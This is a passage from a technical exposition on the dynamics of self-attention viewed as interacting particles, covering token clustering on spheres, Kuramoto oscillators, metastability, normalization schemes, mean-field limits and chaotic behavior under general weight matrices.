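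Next, one has to show that every equilibrium other than full agreement has an uphill way out. Criscitiello and colleagues choose a random vector g and push all tokens toward it at once, moving token i in the direction g − ⟨xᵢ, g⟩xᵢ. At an equilibrium, small pushes do not change the energy to first order, so the second derivative decides whether it rises. Write sᵢⱼ for ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. Averaged over all choices of g, the second derivative is at least a positive constant times

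Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(βsᵢⱼ)·(1 − sᵢⱼ)·(d − 2 − sᵢⱼ)

With d ≥ 3, no term is negative, and any two tokens that differ contribute a positive one. The average is then positive, so at least one choice of g raises the energy. For example, the pulls between three tokens spaced evenly around the equator of an ordinary sphere cancel. If all three move a little toward the north pole, they get closer together and their pulls no longer cancel.

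The last step is to show that almost no starting arrangement leads to one of these equilibria. A hiker who always walks straight uphill reaches the exact middle of a mountain pass only by starting on one of a few special lines on the map. The center-stable manifold theorem generalizes this to any number of dimensions. The starts that lead to a saddle lie on surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space of all arrangements, and together these surfaces have zero volume. Since every trajectory converges to some equilibrium, almost every start leads to full agreement.

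### Tokens on a circle and Kuramoto's oscillators

On a circle, d = 2 and the last factor in the sum above becomes −sᵢⱼ, which is negative for any two tokens less than 90 degrees apart. The proof fails there because a circle has no north pole for evenly spaced tokens to move toward. Criscitiello and colleagues show that this obstacle is real by replacing the exponential with another smooth, increasing and convex function, chosen so that tokens attract almost exclusively those within about a quarter-turn. With five or more tokens, a random start then has a positive probability of ending in a spread-out arrangement.

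The circle also connects attention to a classic model of synchronization. If θᵢ is the angle of token i, the unnormalized flow becomes

dθᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ exp(β cos(θᵢ − θⱼ))·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

At β = 0 this is Yoshiki Kuramoto's 1975 model of coupled oscillators, in the special case where they all have the same natural frequency. In the general model each oscillator has its own frequency, and they synchronize only if the coupling is strong enough. Tokens in the self-attention flow have no motion of their own that could keep them apart, so any attraction is enough to bring them together. Raising β above zero makes nearby tokens attract each other more strongly than distant ones.

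Early proofs of agreement on the circle covered only small or large β. Criscitiello and colleagues proved it for β up to 1, and Geshkovski and colleagues proved it for β above about n²/π², where n is the number of tokens. With 32 tokens, that threshold is about 104. The second proof steps from each token to a near neighbor and adds up the distances, so it requires a larger β as n grows. Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao (2025), in *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*, instead sum an estimate over all the gaps between neighboring tokens and get a condition that does not depend on n. They prove agreement for every β ≥ −0.16, which includes slightly negative values where distant tokens pull slightly harder than near ones. Below −2/3, agreement is no longer guaranteed when n is large or a multiple of three.

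### How fast the tokens merge

A network has only dozens of layers, so it matters how long agreement takes, and the general theorem gives no rate. Geshkovski and colleagues do prove one for tokens that all start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some direction w satisfies ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ > 0 for every token. There are then constants C and λ > 0 such that

‖xᵢ(t) − x*‖ ≤ C·exp(−λt)

where x* is the final meeting point. To see why the tokens close in, take the one farthest from w. All the others are at least as close to w, so none of them can pull it farther away, and the region that contains the tokens never widens. This argument needs only positive attention weights, so it works for any query and key matrices as long as the value matrix stays the identity.

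When d is at least n, random tokens lie in one hemisphere with probability one. For longer texts the probability follows from a formula of J. G. Wendel:

2^−(n−1) · Σₖ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n − 1. If the vectors have 896 components, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the probability is exactly one half for 1,792 random tokens and about two in a million for 2,000. However, the vectors in a trained model are not random, so these probabilities are weak evidence of whether real texts meet the condition.

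The guaranteed rate is also very conservative. Once every token is within 60 degrees of x*, the gap 1 − ⟨xᵢ, x*⟩ for the farthest token shrinks at a rate of at least 1/(2n·exp(2β)). For 32 tokens and β = 1, that is 0.002 per unit of time. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for the unnormalized flow that does not get worse with more tokens, but it requires the tokens to start in a narrow cap, within about 3 degrees of its center at β = 1.

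### The case of equal angles

An exact answer is available if all pairs of tokens start with the same inner product ρ. By symmetry they keep a common value at all later times, so a single number describes the whole system. To find its rate of change, consider the inner product of tokens i and k as token i moves. The pull of token k adds 1 − ρ² to it, and each of the n − 2 other tokens adds ρ − ρ². Each of these pulls has the weight exp(βρ)/(exp(β) + (n − 1)exp(βρ)). Token k moves in the same way, which doubles the result:

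dρ/dt = 2·exp(βρ)·(1 − ρ)·((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (exp(β) + (n − 1)exp(βρ))

At right angles, ρ = 0 and the speed is 2/(exp(β) + n − 1). Sharper attention makes it smaller. For 32 tokens that start at right angles, the equation gives these values:

| β | Weight of each token on itself at the start | Initial speed of ρ | Time until ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.059 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.023 | 7.0 |
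| 9 | 0.996 | 0.00025 | 179 |

The second column explains the delay. A token's match with itself is 1, and its match with every other token is 0. As β grows, each token puts nearly all its attention on itself, which does not move it. At β = 9, the other 31 tokens share less than half a percent of the attention. The tokens still approach one another, but ρ takes about 140 of the 179 units of time to reach even 0.1. The number of layers in one unit depends on the size of a real model's updates. If one unit is one layer, tokens with β = 1 would merge within the first few layers, while tokens with β = 9 would still be far apart at the end of an 88-layer network.

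Once the tokens are close together, sharpness hardly affects how fast they converge. Their matches are nearly equal, so attention spreads evenly and 1 − ρ shrinks in proportion to exp(−2t) for every β. This rate of 2 is almost a thousand times the 0.002 that the hemisphere proof guarantees for the same 32 tokens at β = 1.

In the unnormalized flow, greater sharpness speeds up clustering for tokens that start at right angles. Their initial speed is 2/n for every β, but Rigollet shows that the final rate is 2·exp(β). The delay in the normalized flow therefore comes from dividing by Zᵢ, which splits a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. The two flows have the same equilibria and long-run outcome, but they can differ greatly over the number of layers in a network.

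Random vectors with many components are nearly at right angles to one another, so they come close to the equal-angle case. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that for fixed n and β and a large enough dimension d, all inner products stay close to the solution of the equation, with probability at least 1 − 2n²/d^(1/64). The exponent 1/64 makes this guarantee useless in practice, since for 32 tokens the bound is positive only when d has more than 200 digits. In simulations, the equation works at much smaller d. They ran the flow from 1,024 random starts with 32 tokens and recorded when pairs of tokens reached an inner product of 0.999. The measured boundary between clustered and unclustered states was blurred at d = 8, but at d = 1,024 it was sharp and followed the equation closely.

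In low dimensions with sharp attention, the simulated tokens first gathered in several groups, which lasted a long time before they merged. Mean-shift clustering, an older method of data analysis, helps explain why groups form. It places a bell-shaped bump on every data point, adds the bumps into a landscape, and moves each point uphill to the nearest peak. Points that reach the same peak form a cluster. A variant called blurring mean-shift rebuilds the landscape as the points move. Rigollet shows that on a sphere, with Gaussian bumps of width 1/√β, this variant is the same as the self-attention flow except for the unit of time. This works because ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = 2 − 2⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ for unit vectors, so the bump exp(−β‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2) is a constant times exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩). At low β, the bumps are broad and blend into a single hill, and raising β narrows them until the landscape has many separate peaks.

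### Without normalization, several clusters remain

Before they put the tokens on a sphere, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied attention without normalization:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ AᵢⱼVxⱼ

Here V is the value matrix, Q and K can differ from the identity, and all three are the same at every depth. Most tokens now run off to infinity. If V is the identity, for example, their lengths typically grow like exp(t). To find a pattern in this, the paper follows the rescaled tokens zᵢ = exp(−tV)xᵢ, which obey

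dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ AᵢⱼV(zⱼ − zᵢ)

With V equal to the identity, each rescaled token moves toward a weighted average of the others, so the smallest convex shape containing them all shrinks. It does not shrink to a point, because the attention weights still depend on the original vectors, which keep growing. Since ⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩ equals exp(2t)·⟨Qzᵢ, Kzⱼ⟩, this growth has the same effect as sharpening attention exponentially with depth. Each token soon puts nearly all its weight on its best match, and the shape stops shrinking, leaving a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. In simulations, nearly all tokens ended up at the corners, and there were far fewer corners than tokens.

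The corners lie in different directions from the origin, and dividing a vector by exp(t) does not change its direction. So without normalization, the tokens end up pointing in several directions, whereas on the sphere they almost always end up pointing in the same one. Keeping the vectors at a constant length also keeps the sharpness constant, so distant groups still attract each other enough to merge eventually.

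For other value matrices the limiting shape depends on the eigenvalues, the factors by which V stretches vectors along certain special directions:

| Value matrix V | Condition on Q and K | Where the tokens end up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | QᵀK positive definite | On the boundary of a polytope, or at the origin |
| One dominant eigenvalue, positive, with a single direction φ | ⟨Qφ, Kφ⟩ > 0 | On at most three parallel hyperplanes |
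| One dominant positive eigenvalue shared by several directions | QᵀK positive definite | On a polytope or at the origin in those directions, anywhere in the rest |
| Minus the identity | QᵀK equal to the identity | At the origin, even without rescaling |

A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In the second row, then, the tokens converge only in their position along one direction and can differ in all others. This is much weaker clustering than a collapse to one point. This case is also closer to real weights, since some of ALBERT's trained value matrices have such a dominant eigenvalue, as do about 14 percent of random 128 × 128 matrices.

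In the simplest case, each token is a single positive or negative number, with V > 0 and QK > 0. For almost all starting values, the smallest and largest tokens come to receive all the attention, so every entry of the attention matrix converges to 0 or 1. Geshkovski and colleagues call these tokens leaders.

### The limit of infinitely many tokens

With a million tokens it is natural to describe a crowd instead of individuals. Let μ be the distribution of tokens over the sphere. In the unnormalized flow, a token at x has the velocity

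v(x) = Pₓ(∫ exp(β⟨x, y⟩)·y dμ(y))

and the distribution changes according to the continuity equation

∂μ/∂t + div(μv) = 0

Under this equation, tokens move but never appear or vanish. If μ consists of n separate points, the equation reproduces the original flow exactly. μ can also be a smooth density, which describes infinitely many tokens. Mathematicians call this case the mean-field limit.

An argument by Roland Dobrushin shows that a large but finite set of tokens stays close to the density it was drawn from, but only for a while. The difference between them at time t can be as large as exp(Ct) times the initial difference, for some constant C. If the tokens are drawn at random, the initial difference shrinks slowly as their number n grows, in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), where d is the number of components in each token. With 896 components, halving it would take 2⁸⁹⁵ times as many tokens.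 A theorem about the long-run behavior of a finite set of tokens therefore does not carry over to the density.

The proof for finitely many tokens doesn't carry over either. Chen and colleagues place a fraction ε of the tokens at one pole and the rest at the opposite pole, which gives an equilibrium for every ε. As ε approaches zero, these equilibria come arbitrarily close to full agreement, each with a different energy, which contradicts Łojasiewicz's inequality. This cannot happen with n tokens because a nonzero ε is at least 1/n. Pushing all tokens in one direction still shows that full agreement is the only peak of the energy when d ≥ 3, but the center-stable manifold theorem has no infinite-dimensional version to show that trajectories avoid the saddles.

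Chen and colleagues nevertheless prove convergence for weak sharpness. The starting density must be square-integrable, which excludes extreme concentration, and the average of all token vectors must not be zero. Then there is a threshold β₀ such that for |β| < β₀, the distribution converges to a single point x*. After some initial time T₀,

W₂(μₜ, x*) ≤ C₀·exp(−t/100)

W₂ is a distance between distributions, here the root-mean-square distance of the tokens from x*. The rate of 1/100 is the first explicit rate for β > 0 that does not require all tokens to start close together or in one hemisphere. It has little practical value, because the bound takes about 70 units of time to fall by half, and β₀, C₀ and T₀ all depend on the starting density.

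Some upper limit on β is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues give an example on the circle with β = 100, in which a third of the tokens form a narrow, symmetric group around one point and the other two-thirds form a similar group on the opposite side. Tokens within a group attract one another with weights near exp(100), but the weights between the groups are near exp(−100). Each group contracts to a point, and because of the symmetry the two points stay exactly opposite forever. A finite number of tokens drawn at random from the same density would not be perfectly symmetric, and by the theorem of Polyanskiy and colleagues they would all eventually merge, but with forces as weak as exp(−100) this would take more layers than any network could have.

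## Why clusters last: slow merging and the effect of normalization

The theorem on full agreement assumes unlimited depth, but a language model has only a few dozen layers. When attention is sharp, tokens gather into several groups fairly early. These groups are metastable states rather than attractors, because they do eventually merge, but too slowly to finish in a network of realistic depth.

### The pull between two groups

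Suppose half of the tokens have merged at one point of the sphere and half at another, and let s be the inner product of the two points. A token divides its attention between its own group and the other in proportion to exp(β) and exp(βs), so the other group's share is

w = 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − s)))

Only this share moves the token, and the two groups approach each other according to

ds/dt = 2(1 − s²)/(1 + exp(β(1 − s)))

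Solving this for groups that start at right angles gives the following times:

| β | Share of attention on the other group at the start | Time until they are 60 degrees apart | Time until s = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 15 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1,115 | 1,130 |

If one unit of time is one layer, the groups merge within 20 layers at β = 5 but need more than a thousand at β = 10. They spend nearly all of that time covering the first third of the distance. As they get closer, the exponential in the denominator shrinks and the pull between them grows, so they cover the rest quickly.

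Groups form much faster than they merge. When there are many tokens, each attends mostly to neighbors within a distance of about 1/√β. The average of these neighbors is shifted slightly toward the side where tokens are denser, by (1/β)·∇log μ, where μ is the density of tokens. Tokens therefore move at speeds of order 1/β and form groups in a time of order β, while groups take a time of order exp(cβ) to merge, where c depends on how far apart they are.

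Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, show that with this velocity the density follows the heat equation run backward. Heat flow smooths out bumps, so its reverse sharpens them until each becomes a point. To check this, they simulated 10,000 tokens at β = 10 whose density had three bumps around a circle, and the clusters formed where the backward equation predicted. Their proof stops when the first bump collapses.

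### A guaranteed lifetime

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that groups last exponentially long, for any number of groups. The tokens start in small caps of the sphere, so that each token x satisfies ⟨x, w⟩ ≥ 1 − ε, where w is the center of its cap. Let α be the largest inner product between points of different caps, measured after doubling ε. If the caps are small compared with the gaps between them, every token stays inside its doubled cap at least until

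T₂ = (ε/n)·exp((1 − α)β)

The bound comes from estimating how fast the token farthest from the center of its cap can move outward. The other tokens in the cap can only pull it inward. Each token outside the cap gets at most exp(αβ)/exp(β) of this token's attention, and there are fewer than n of them, so together they move it outward at a speed below n·exp(−(1 − α)β). To leave the doubled cap, its inner product with w has to fall by another ε. Dividing ε by the bound on the speed gives T₂.

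Tokens within a cap move together until their squared distances are at most 2exp(−λβ), for some λ > 0. This takes a time proportional to β, because the distances shrink exponentially. The proven bound on this time is of order β only if ε is about 1/β or smaller. For wider caps, the bound grows exponentially with β, which Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues attribute to coarse estimates in the proof.

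The guarantee applies only when attention is sharp. For ten tokens with ε = 0.01 and α = 0, the caps are not well separated enough at β = 10, so the theorem does not apply. At β = 20, it guarantees a lifetime of about 485,000 time units. In simulations, groups last a long time at much lower sharpness. In one run with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two groups had formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356.

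Another limit is that the tokens must start out grouped. Points drawn from a suitable mixture of Gaussians usually meet this condition. A large number of random points on a circle almost never do, although groups still form from them in simulations. In high dimensions, each random token starts as its own group, as in the equal-angle model at β = 9.

### The nearest groups merge first

With more than two groups, the distances between them determine the order of merging, because the pull between two groups with inner product s is proportional to exp(−β(1 − s)). If one pair has an inner product of 0.5 and another 0.3, the pull between the closer pair is exp(0.2β) times as strong, apart from a modest geometric factor. That is about 7 times at β = 10 and 22,000 times at β = 50.

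Bruno and colleagues make this exact for groups of equal size. They measure time in units of exp(β(1 − s)), where s is the inner product of the closest pair of groups, and let β go to infinity. In the limit, the closest two groups move toward each other along the shortest arc while all others stand still, and this holds until just before the two meet. Geshkovski and colleagues follow the dynamics past the mergers, but only on a circle, for specially prepared starting positions, and with a modified rule that fuses tokens once they are within about 1/β of each other.

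The interaction energy then climbs in steps, staying almost level between mergers and jumping at each one. For tokens in separated groups, exp(βs) is negligible compared with exp(β), so the energy, as a fraction of its maximum, is close to the sum of the squares of each group's share of the tokens. Four equal groups give 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The sum rises to 0.375 when two of them merge, to 0.5 when the other two merge, and to 1 when the last two groups merge. Between mergers the energy's slope is exponentially small, so a trajectory that follows the slope hardly moves.

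A small change in the tokens from one layer to the next is therefore poor evidence that they have reached an attractor.

### How many groups form first

*Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) calculates how many groups form when tokens start at random positions on a circle and follow the unnormalized flow. A perfectly even spread is an unstable equilibrium. Random placement leaves small ripples in the density, and a ripple with k peaks grows exponentially at a rate proportional to k²·Iₖ(β), where Iₖ is a modified Bessel function. The fastest-growing ripple dominates, and each of its peaks becomes a group.

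For large β, Iₖ(β) is roughly proportional to exp(−k²/(2β)), so the growth rate is largest near k = √(2β). This formula gives 3.2 at β = 5, 3.7 at β = 7 and about 14 at β = 100. For β = 5 and β = 7, the exact Bessel functions give 3 and 4, which match the number of groups in simulations with 10,000 tokens. The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many tokens. Its last step, in which each peak contracts to a single point, depends on an assumption that Bruno and colleagues find plausible but do not prove.

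Rigollet describes a count based on mean-shift clustering, which moves points uphill on a landscape of bumps. For n points drawn from a Gaussian on a line, the landscape has on the order of √(β log β) peaks, provided β lies between a small power of n and nearly n². This agrees with the estimate for the circle, apart from the logarithmic factor. But both estimates are for one dimension, and token vectors have hundreds or thousands. A high-dimensional sphere has room for far more separate groups, and neither estimate gives their number.

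### Normalization before attention slows the clock

All of these times assume that the model rescales each token to length 1 after attention has updated it. The original transformer did this, and engineers call it Post-LN. GPT-2 and the Llama models instead normalize the vectors that enter attention and leave the residual stream itself free to grow, which is Pre-LN. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, compared six such schemes. They followed only the direction θᵢ of each token, because a model normalizes once more before it predicts the next token. In every scheme, the directions obey

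dθᵢ/dt = (1/sᵢ)·Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼθⱼ)

where sᵢ is a speed factor. For Post-LN, sᵢ = 1. For Pre-LN, sᵢ is the token's length rᵢ, since an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

If all tokens have the same length r, their directions follow the same path as under Post-LN, but at 1/r times the speed. Once the tokens point in roughly the same direction, attention adds a vector of length about 1 per unit of time in that direction, so r grows like t. The speed then falls like 1/t, and by time t the tokens have moved about as far along the path as they would under Post-LN in time ln t. Under Post-LN, the gap 1 − ρ in the equal-angle model shrinks like exp(−2t), so here it shrinks like exp(−2 ln t) = 1/t².

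At t = 10, ignoring constants, the gap is 0.000000002 under Post-LN and 0.01 under Pre-LN, about five million times larger. The table gives all six schemes, with initial speeds for 32 perpendicular tokens of length 1 at β = 1:

| Scheme | Where it normalizes | Initial speed of ρ | Late gap 1 − ρ | Gap at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | After the update | 0.059 | exp(−2t) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pre-LN | Before attention | 0.059 | 1/t² | 0.01 |
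| Mix-LN | Post-LN in early layers, Pre-LN in later ones | 0.059 | 1/t² | 0.01 |
| Peri-LN | Before attention and on its output | 0.32 | 1/t² | 0.01 |
| nGPT, constant step size 1 | On attention's output and after the update | 0.32 | exp(−2t) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Square-root scaling | Post-LN, with updates divided by √(t + 1) | 0.059 | exp(−4√t) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Karagodin and colleagues favor Peri-LN because it moves tokens quickly in the first layers and slowly in the last ones, so that both sets of layers contribute. The early speed advantage depends on attention being spread broadly across tokens (small β). At β = 5, the initial speeds are close, at 0.013 for Peri-LN and 0.011 for Post-LN. They also list nGPT among the slow schemes, but their formula for a constant step size gives exponential decay.

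The contrast between Post-LN and Pre-LN also holds when the angles between tokens are unequal. For tokens that start in a narrow cone, with fairly general query and key matrices, Karagodin and colleagues prove that the spread shrinks at a constant rate under Post-LN and at a rate proportional to 1/t under Pre-LN. Pre-LN does not prevent tokens from agreeing in the long run, at least when there are fewer than exp(β) of them. For larger numbers of tokens, Karagodin and colleagues could not rule out that some token's length stops growing.

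The slower clock makes separate groups last much longer. At β = 5, the two perpendicular groups merge in 19 units under Post-LN. Under Pre-LN, tokens that start with length 1 have length close to 1 + t after t layers, because over 99 percent of their attention goes to their own group. After 80 layers, only ln 81 = 4.4 units have passed, and reaching 19 would take well over 100 million layers.

That figure depends on identity weights, which make every update add to the length. In experiments on transformers with random weights, lengths grow only like √t. At that rate, the clock would read about 16 after 80 layers, and the groups would be close to merging. Karagodin and colleagues also simulated attention with random weights, and Post-LN again brought the tokens together faster than Pre-LN.

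### Feed-forward blocks and position

Every result so far leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold a large part of a real model's weights. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) adds one to the flow. The block pushes each token in a direction that depends only on that token's position. If the block's output weights are parallel to its input weights, this push is the slope of a fixed landscape on the sphere, and the total energy is the attention energy plus the tokens' average height in this landscape.

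When tokens attract one another, the total energy is still highest when they form a single cluster, now at the landscape's highest point. In simulations at β = 10, the cluster positions changed with each random start under pure attention, but were nearly the same in ten runs with a feed-forward block. Several clusters often remained when a simulation stopped, even though the landscape had only one peak, and Álvarez-López and colleagues consider these clusters metastable. If a landscape has several peaks, a cluster might stay on each one permanently, because the exponentially weak pull between clusters cannot move one off a steep peak.

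When the value matrix is minus the identity, tokens repel one another, and attention alone spreads them evenly. Adding a feed-forward block generally makes them gather at separate points. On a circle with large β, an arc of length 1/(2√β) can hold at most about 57 percent of the tokens in a stable equilibrium with several clusters. The repulsion therefore prevents the tokens from all converging to a single point, even with unlimited depth.

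Information about word order can also change the final state. *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables* (Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) studies rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to each token's position in the text. In the paper's version of the flow, the energy is highest when tokens at different positions in the text are at different points on a circle. However, this flow also rotates the values, which standard rotary encoding does not. With unrotated values and identity weights, the state in which all tokens coincide is still an equilibrium.

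### Very sharp attention with general weights

In physics terms, the limit of large β is a low-temperature limit, since β acts as an inverse temperature (unrelated to the sampling temperature T). Bruno and colleagues found that in this limit, with general query, key and value matrices, an additional phase comes before the grouping. If the tokens cover the whole sphere, a token at x always has another token in the direction KᵀQx, and nearly all its attention goes to that one. The token therefore moves toward VKᵀQx regardless of how the rest are arranged. Within a time of order 1, the tokens flatten onto the directions that VKᵀQ stretches most. If there is only one such direction, they end up at two opposite points.

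Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, measure how well this describes attention at finite β when VKᵀQ is symmetric. Apart from constant factors, the distance between the actual distribution and the flattened one is at most

√(log(β + 1)/β)·exp(Ct) + exp(−ct)

The second term shrinks as the tokens flatten, while the first grows as the effects of finite sharpness build up. The estimate is therefore good only up to times of order log β, and in simulations the distance was smallest at around that time. In one simulation of 200 tokens with β = 100, the tokens first gathered along the top direction of VKᵀQ and later moved to the top direction of V. Alcalde and colleagues observed this switch in simulations but have not proved it. The exponentially long lifetimes apply to clusters under identity-like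 weights, and with other matrices the first arrangement can break up much sooner.

### Random pushes on each token

Rigollet also considers a flow in which every token receives its own random pushes, which represent influences that the equations omit. Unlike the shared noise from random value matrices described earlier, these independent pushes drive tokens apart. On a circle at β = 0, which is Kuramoto's model with noise, the outcome depends on κ, the strength of the attraction relative to the noise. Up to κ = 2, the only stationary distribution is an even spread around the circle, so no cluster survives. A bifurcation occurs at κ = 2, and above it the tokens can gather into a cluster, though the noise keeps them from collapsing to a single point. Mathematicians have mapped some of the stationary states for β > 0, but how noise affects the lifetimes of clusters remains largely open.

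### What is left after the last layer

For a finite stack with sharp attention, the particle model predicts several clusters. At β = 10, with 80 layers of one time unit each, two equal groups merge under Post-LN only if they start less than about 73 degrees apart. Under Pre-LN, with vector lengths that start at 1 and grow linearly, they must start within about 42 degrees. Groups that start farther apart are still separate when the transformer computes its next-token probabilities. The particle model predicts a single cluster only when attention is blunt, as in the equal-angle model at β = 1 under Post-LN.

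## Where the clustering theory fails: general weights and trained models

Most theorems about tokens merging assume that the query, key and value matrices are the identity or close to it. Training produces very different matrices. With some of them, tokens circle forever or seem to move chaotically, even if every layer has the same weights and there are no feed-forward blocks. In many trained networks, the vectors do point in more similar directions at deeper layers, but attraction between tokens is only one possible cause.

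### When attention follows an energy

With identity matrices, attention can only raise the interaction energy, which rules out cycles and chaos. The same argument works for other fixed matrices on the sphere if

V = QᵀK, and QᵀK is symmetric

Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, states this condition in a slightly more general form, for tokens on an ellipsoid. With P = QᵀK, the energy is

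E = (1/(2β)) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, Pxⱼ⟩)

To see where the condition comes from, move token i slightly. The energy changes through the terms in which token i attends to others and through the terms in which others attend to it, so its slope is

½ Σⱼ [exp(β⟨xᵢ, Pxⱼ⟩)·Pxⱼ + exp(β⟨xⱼ, Pxᵢ⟩)·Pᵀxⱼ]

Attention moves token i along Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, Pxⱼ⟩)·Vxⱼ, divided by Zᵢ. This movement doesn't depend on how strongly the other tokens attend to token i. If P is symmetric, the two halves of the slope are equal, and if V also equals P, attention moves the token uphill.

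The usual training objective does not reward either equality. Symmetry means that token i matches token j exactly as well as j matches i, but it may be useful for a pronoun to attend to its noun and not for the noun to attend to the pronoun. V = QᵀK means that the same matrix determines both where a token attends and what it copies from there, but training adjusts V separately from Q and K. For vectors with 896 components, the two equalities together amount to about 1.2 million separate equations, and matrices drawn at random satisfy them with probability zero.

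*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) weakens the condition somewhat. With one attention head, QᵀK can be asymmetric if its antisymmetric part has no effect on the subspace spanned by the starting tokens, but V must then equal the symmetric part. The paper also finds an energy for several heads without normalization, provided that each head works in its own subspace, perpendicular to those of the other heads. These conditions are still exact equalities, so a small change in the weights will usually break them.

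Breaking the condition removes the proof that tokens come to rest. It doesn't follow that they keep moving, so one needs examples.

### Tokens that agree but keep moving

A simple example has tokens on a circle and a value matrix V with rows (1, −2) and (2, 1). If all tokens are at the same point x, the weighted average of their values is Vx, whatever the attention weights are. This equals x + 2y, where y is the unit vector a quarter-turn ahead of x. Projecting onto the circle's tangent at x removes x and leaves 2y. The tokens therefore travel around the circle together at an angular speed of 2 and return to their starting point after a time of π.

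Mireles James proves the general result for three tokens. If V has eigenvalues a ± iκ, the merged tokens circle with period T = 2π/κ, and each circuit multiplies small gaps between them by exp(−aT). The matrix above has eigenvalues 1 ± 2i, so the multiplier is e^(−π), or about 0.043, and the cycle is an attractor. If a were negative, the gaps would grow and the cycle would repel. Q, K and β don't affect the period or the multiplier, because attention weights hardly matter when the values being averaged are nearly the same.

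These tokens merge, as in the theorem for identity weights, but the merged point never stops moving, so merging does not imply that tokens come to rest. Measuring the similarity between tokens would miss this motion. The cycle also persists with coarse steps. A discrete layer that adds Vx to x and rescales the result turns the merged tokens by 45 degrees, so they complete a circuit in eight layers.

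When token vectors have more than two components, merged tokens approach the directions associated with the eigenvalue of V that has the largest real part. If that eigenvalue is complex, the tokens circle.

### Chaos with three tokens

A smooth flow whose rule never changes needs at least three dimensions for chaos. Three tokens on a circle have three angles, so they are just enough. Mireles James simulated them with a value matrix whose eigenvalues are −0.05 ± 2.3i, which makes gaps between merged tokens grow by about 15 percent per circuit. The query and key matrices were fixed and asymmetric, and only β varied:

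| β | Long-run behavior in simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Motion that combines two independent frequencies |
| 0.55 | A stable cycle with period 13.8, in which the tokens stay apart |
| 0.59 | Two frequencies again |
| 0.725 | Apparent chaos |
| 1.25 | Apparent chaos, with Lyapunov exponents of about 0.11, 0 and −0.31 |

The stable cycle seems to appear in a bifurcation near β = 0.41 and to become unstable in another near 0.586. The simulations at β = 0.1 and 1.25 used different starting positions from the other three, so some values of β may have more than one attractor. The positive exponent at β = 1.25 is strong numerical evidence of chaos, but Mireles James does not claim a proof.

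Mireles James then built a system of 60 tokens from twenty of these chaotic groups. One attention head connected the tokens within each group, and a second head, with its output scaled by 0.1, connected different groups. Of the 40 largest Lyapunov exponents, 26 exceeded 0.01, and a second run from a different starting point gave the same number. Twenty separate groups would have only 20 such exponents, so the connections added new directions of instability. In a smaller test, Mireles James connected one chaotic group to two groups that would each follow a stable cycle on their own. The combined system had three exponents above 0.01.

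Whether the combined system stays chaotic depends on how the groups are connected. In another design, a single head handles all attention, and the weights between groups are multiplied by 0.1 before normalization. Two chaotic groups connected this way settled into a cycle with a period of about 64. With a factor of 0.001, the results were reversed. The single-head system stayed chaotic, while the two-head system showed no clear positive exponent. The same factor disturbs the two designs by different amounts, so these comparisons don't show that either design is generally more chaotic.

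None of these systems is close to a language model. Their tokens have two components, and their masks separate groups of three instead of hiding later text. They also run for much longer. For the 60-token system, Mireles James discarded the first 2,000 units of time and averaged over the next 16,000, whereas a network has a few dozen layers. Sensitivity could still matter over a short time. At a constant rate of 0.11 per unit, a small difference would grow more than 6,000-fold in 80 units, though short-term growth can differ greatly from the long-run average.

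Softmax is not essential for such behavior. Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026), whose work Mireles James summarizes, studied linear attention on a circle, which weights tokens by the match itself instead of its exponential. They analyzed clustering, oscillations and bifurcations, mainly for infinitely many tokens, and rewrote the equations as a version of Kuramoto's oscillator model that involves twice the angle between tokens. With identity matrices, two tokens separated by an angle θ attract each other in proportion to cos θ · sin θ, which is half of sin 2θ. Tokens more than 90 degrees apart therefore repel each other, and a random start generally leads to two groups at opposite points.

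### What training does to a looped model

These examples show what attention can do with unrestricted weights, and Tomihari and Karakida studied what it does after training. Their models apply one attention layer repeatedly and add the original input back each time. The rule is therefore the same at every step, as in the theory, but training can set the weights to any values. The main task was solving Sudoku puzzles.

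The most accurate models had a slightly positive largest Lyapunov exponent, about 0.1. Over the 16 loops used in training, that rate multiplies a small difference by about five. Models built to follow an energy function had negative exponents and were less accurate. Tomihari and Karakida saw similar exponents in image classification and language modeling.

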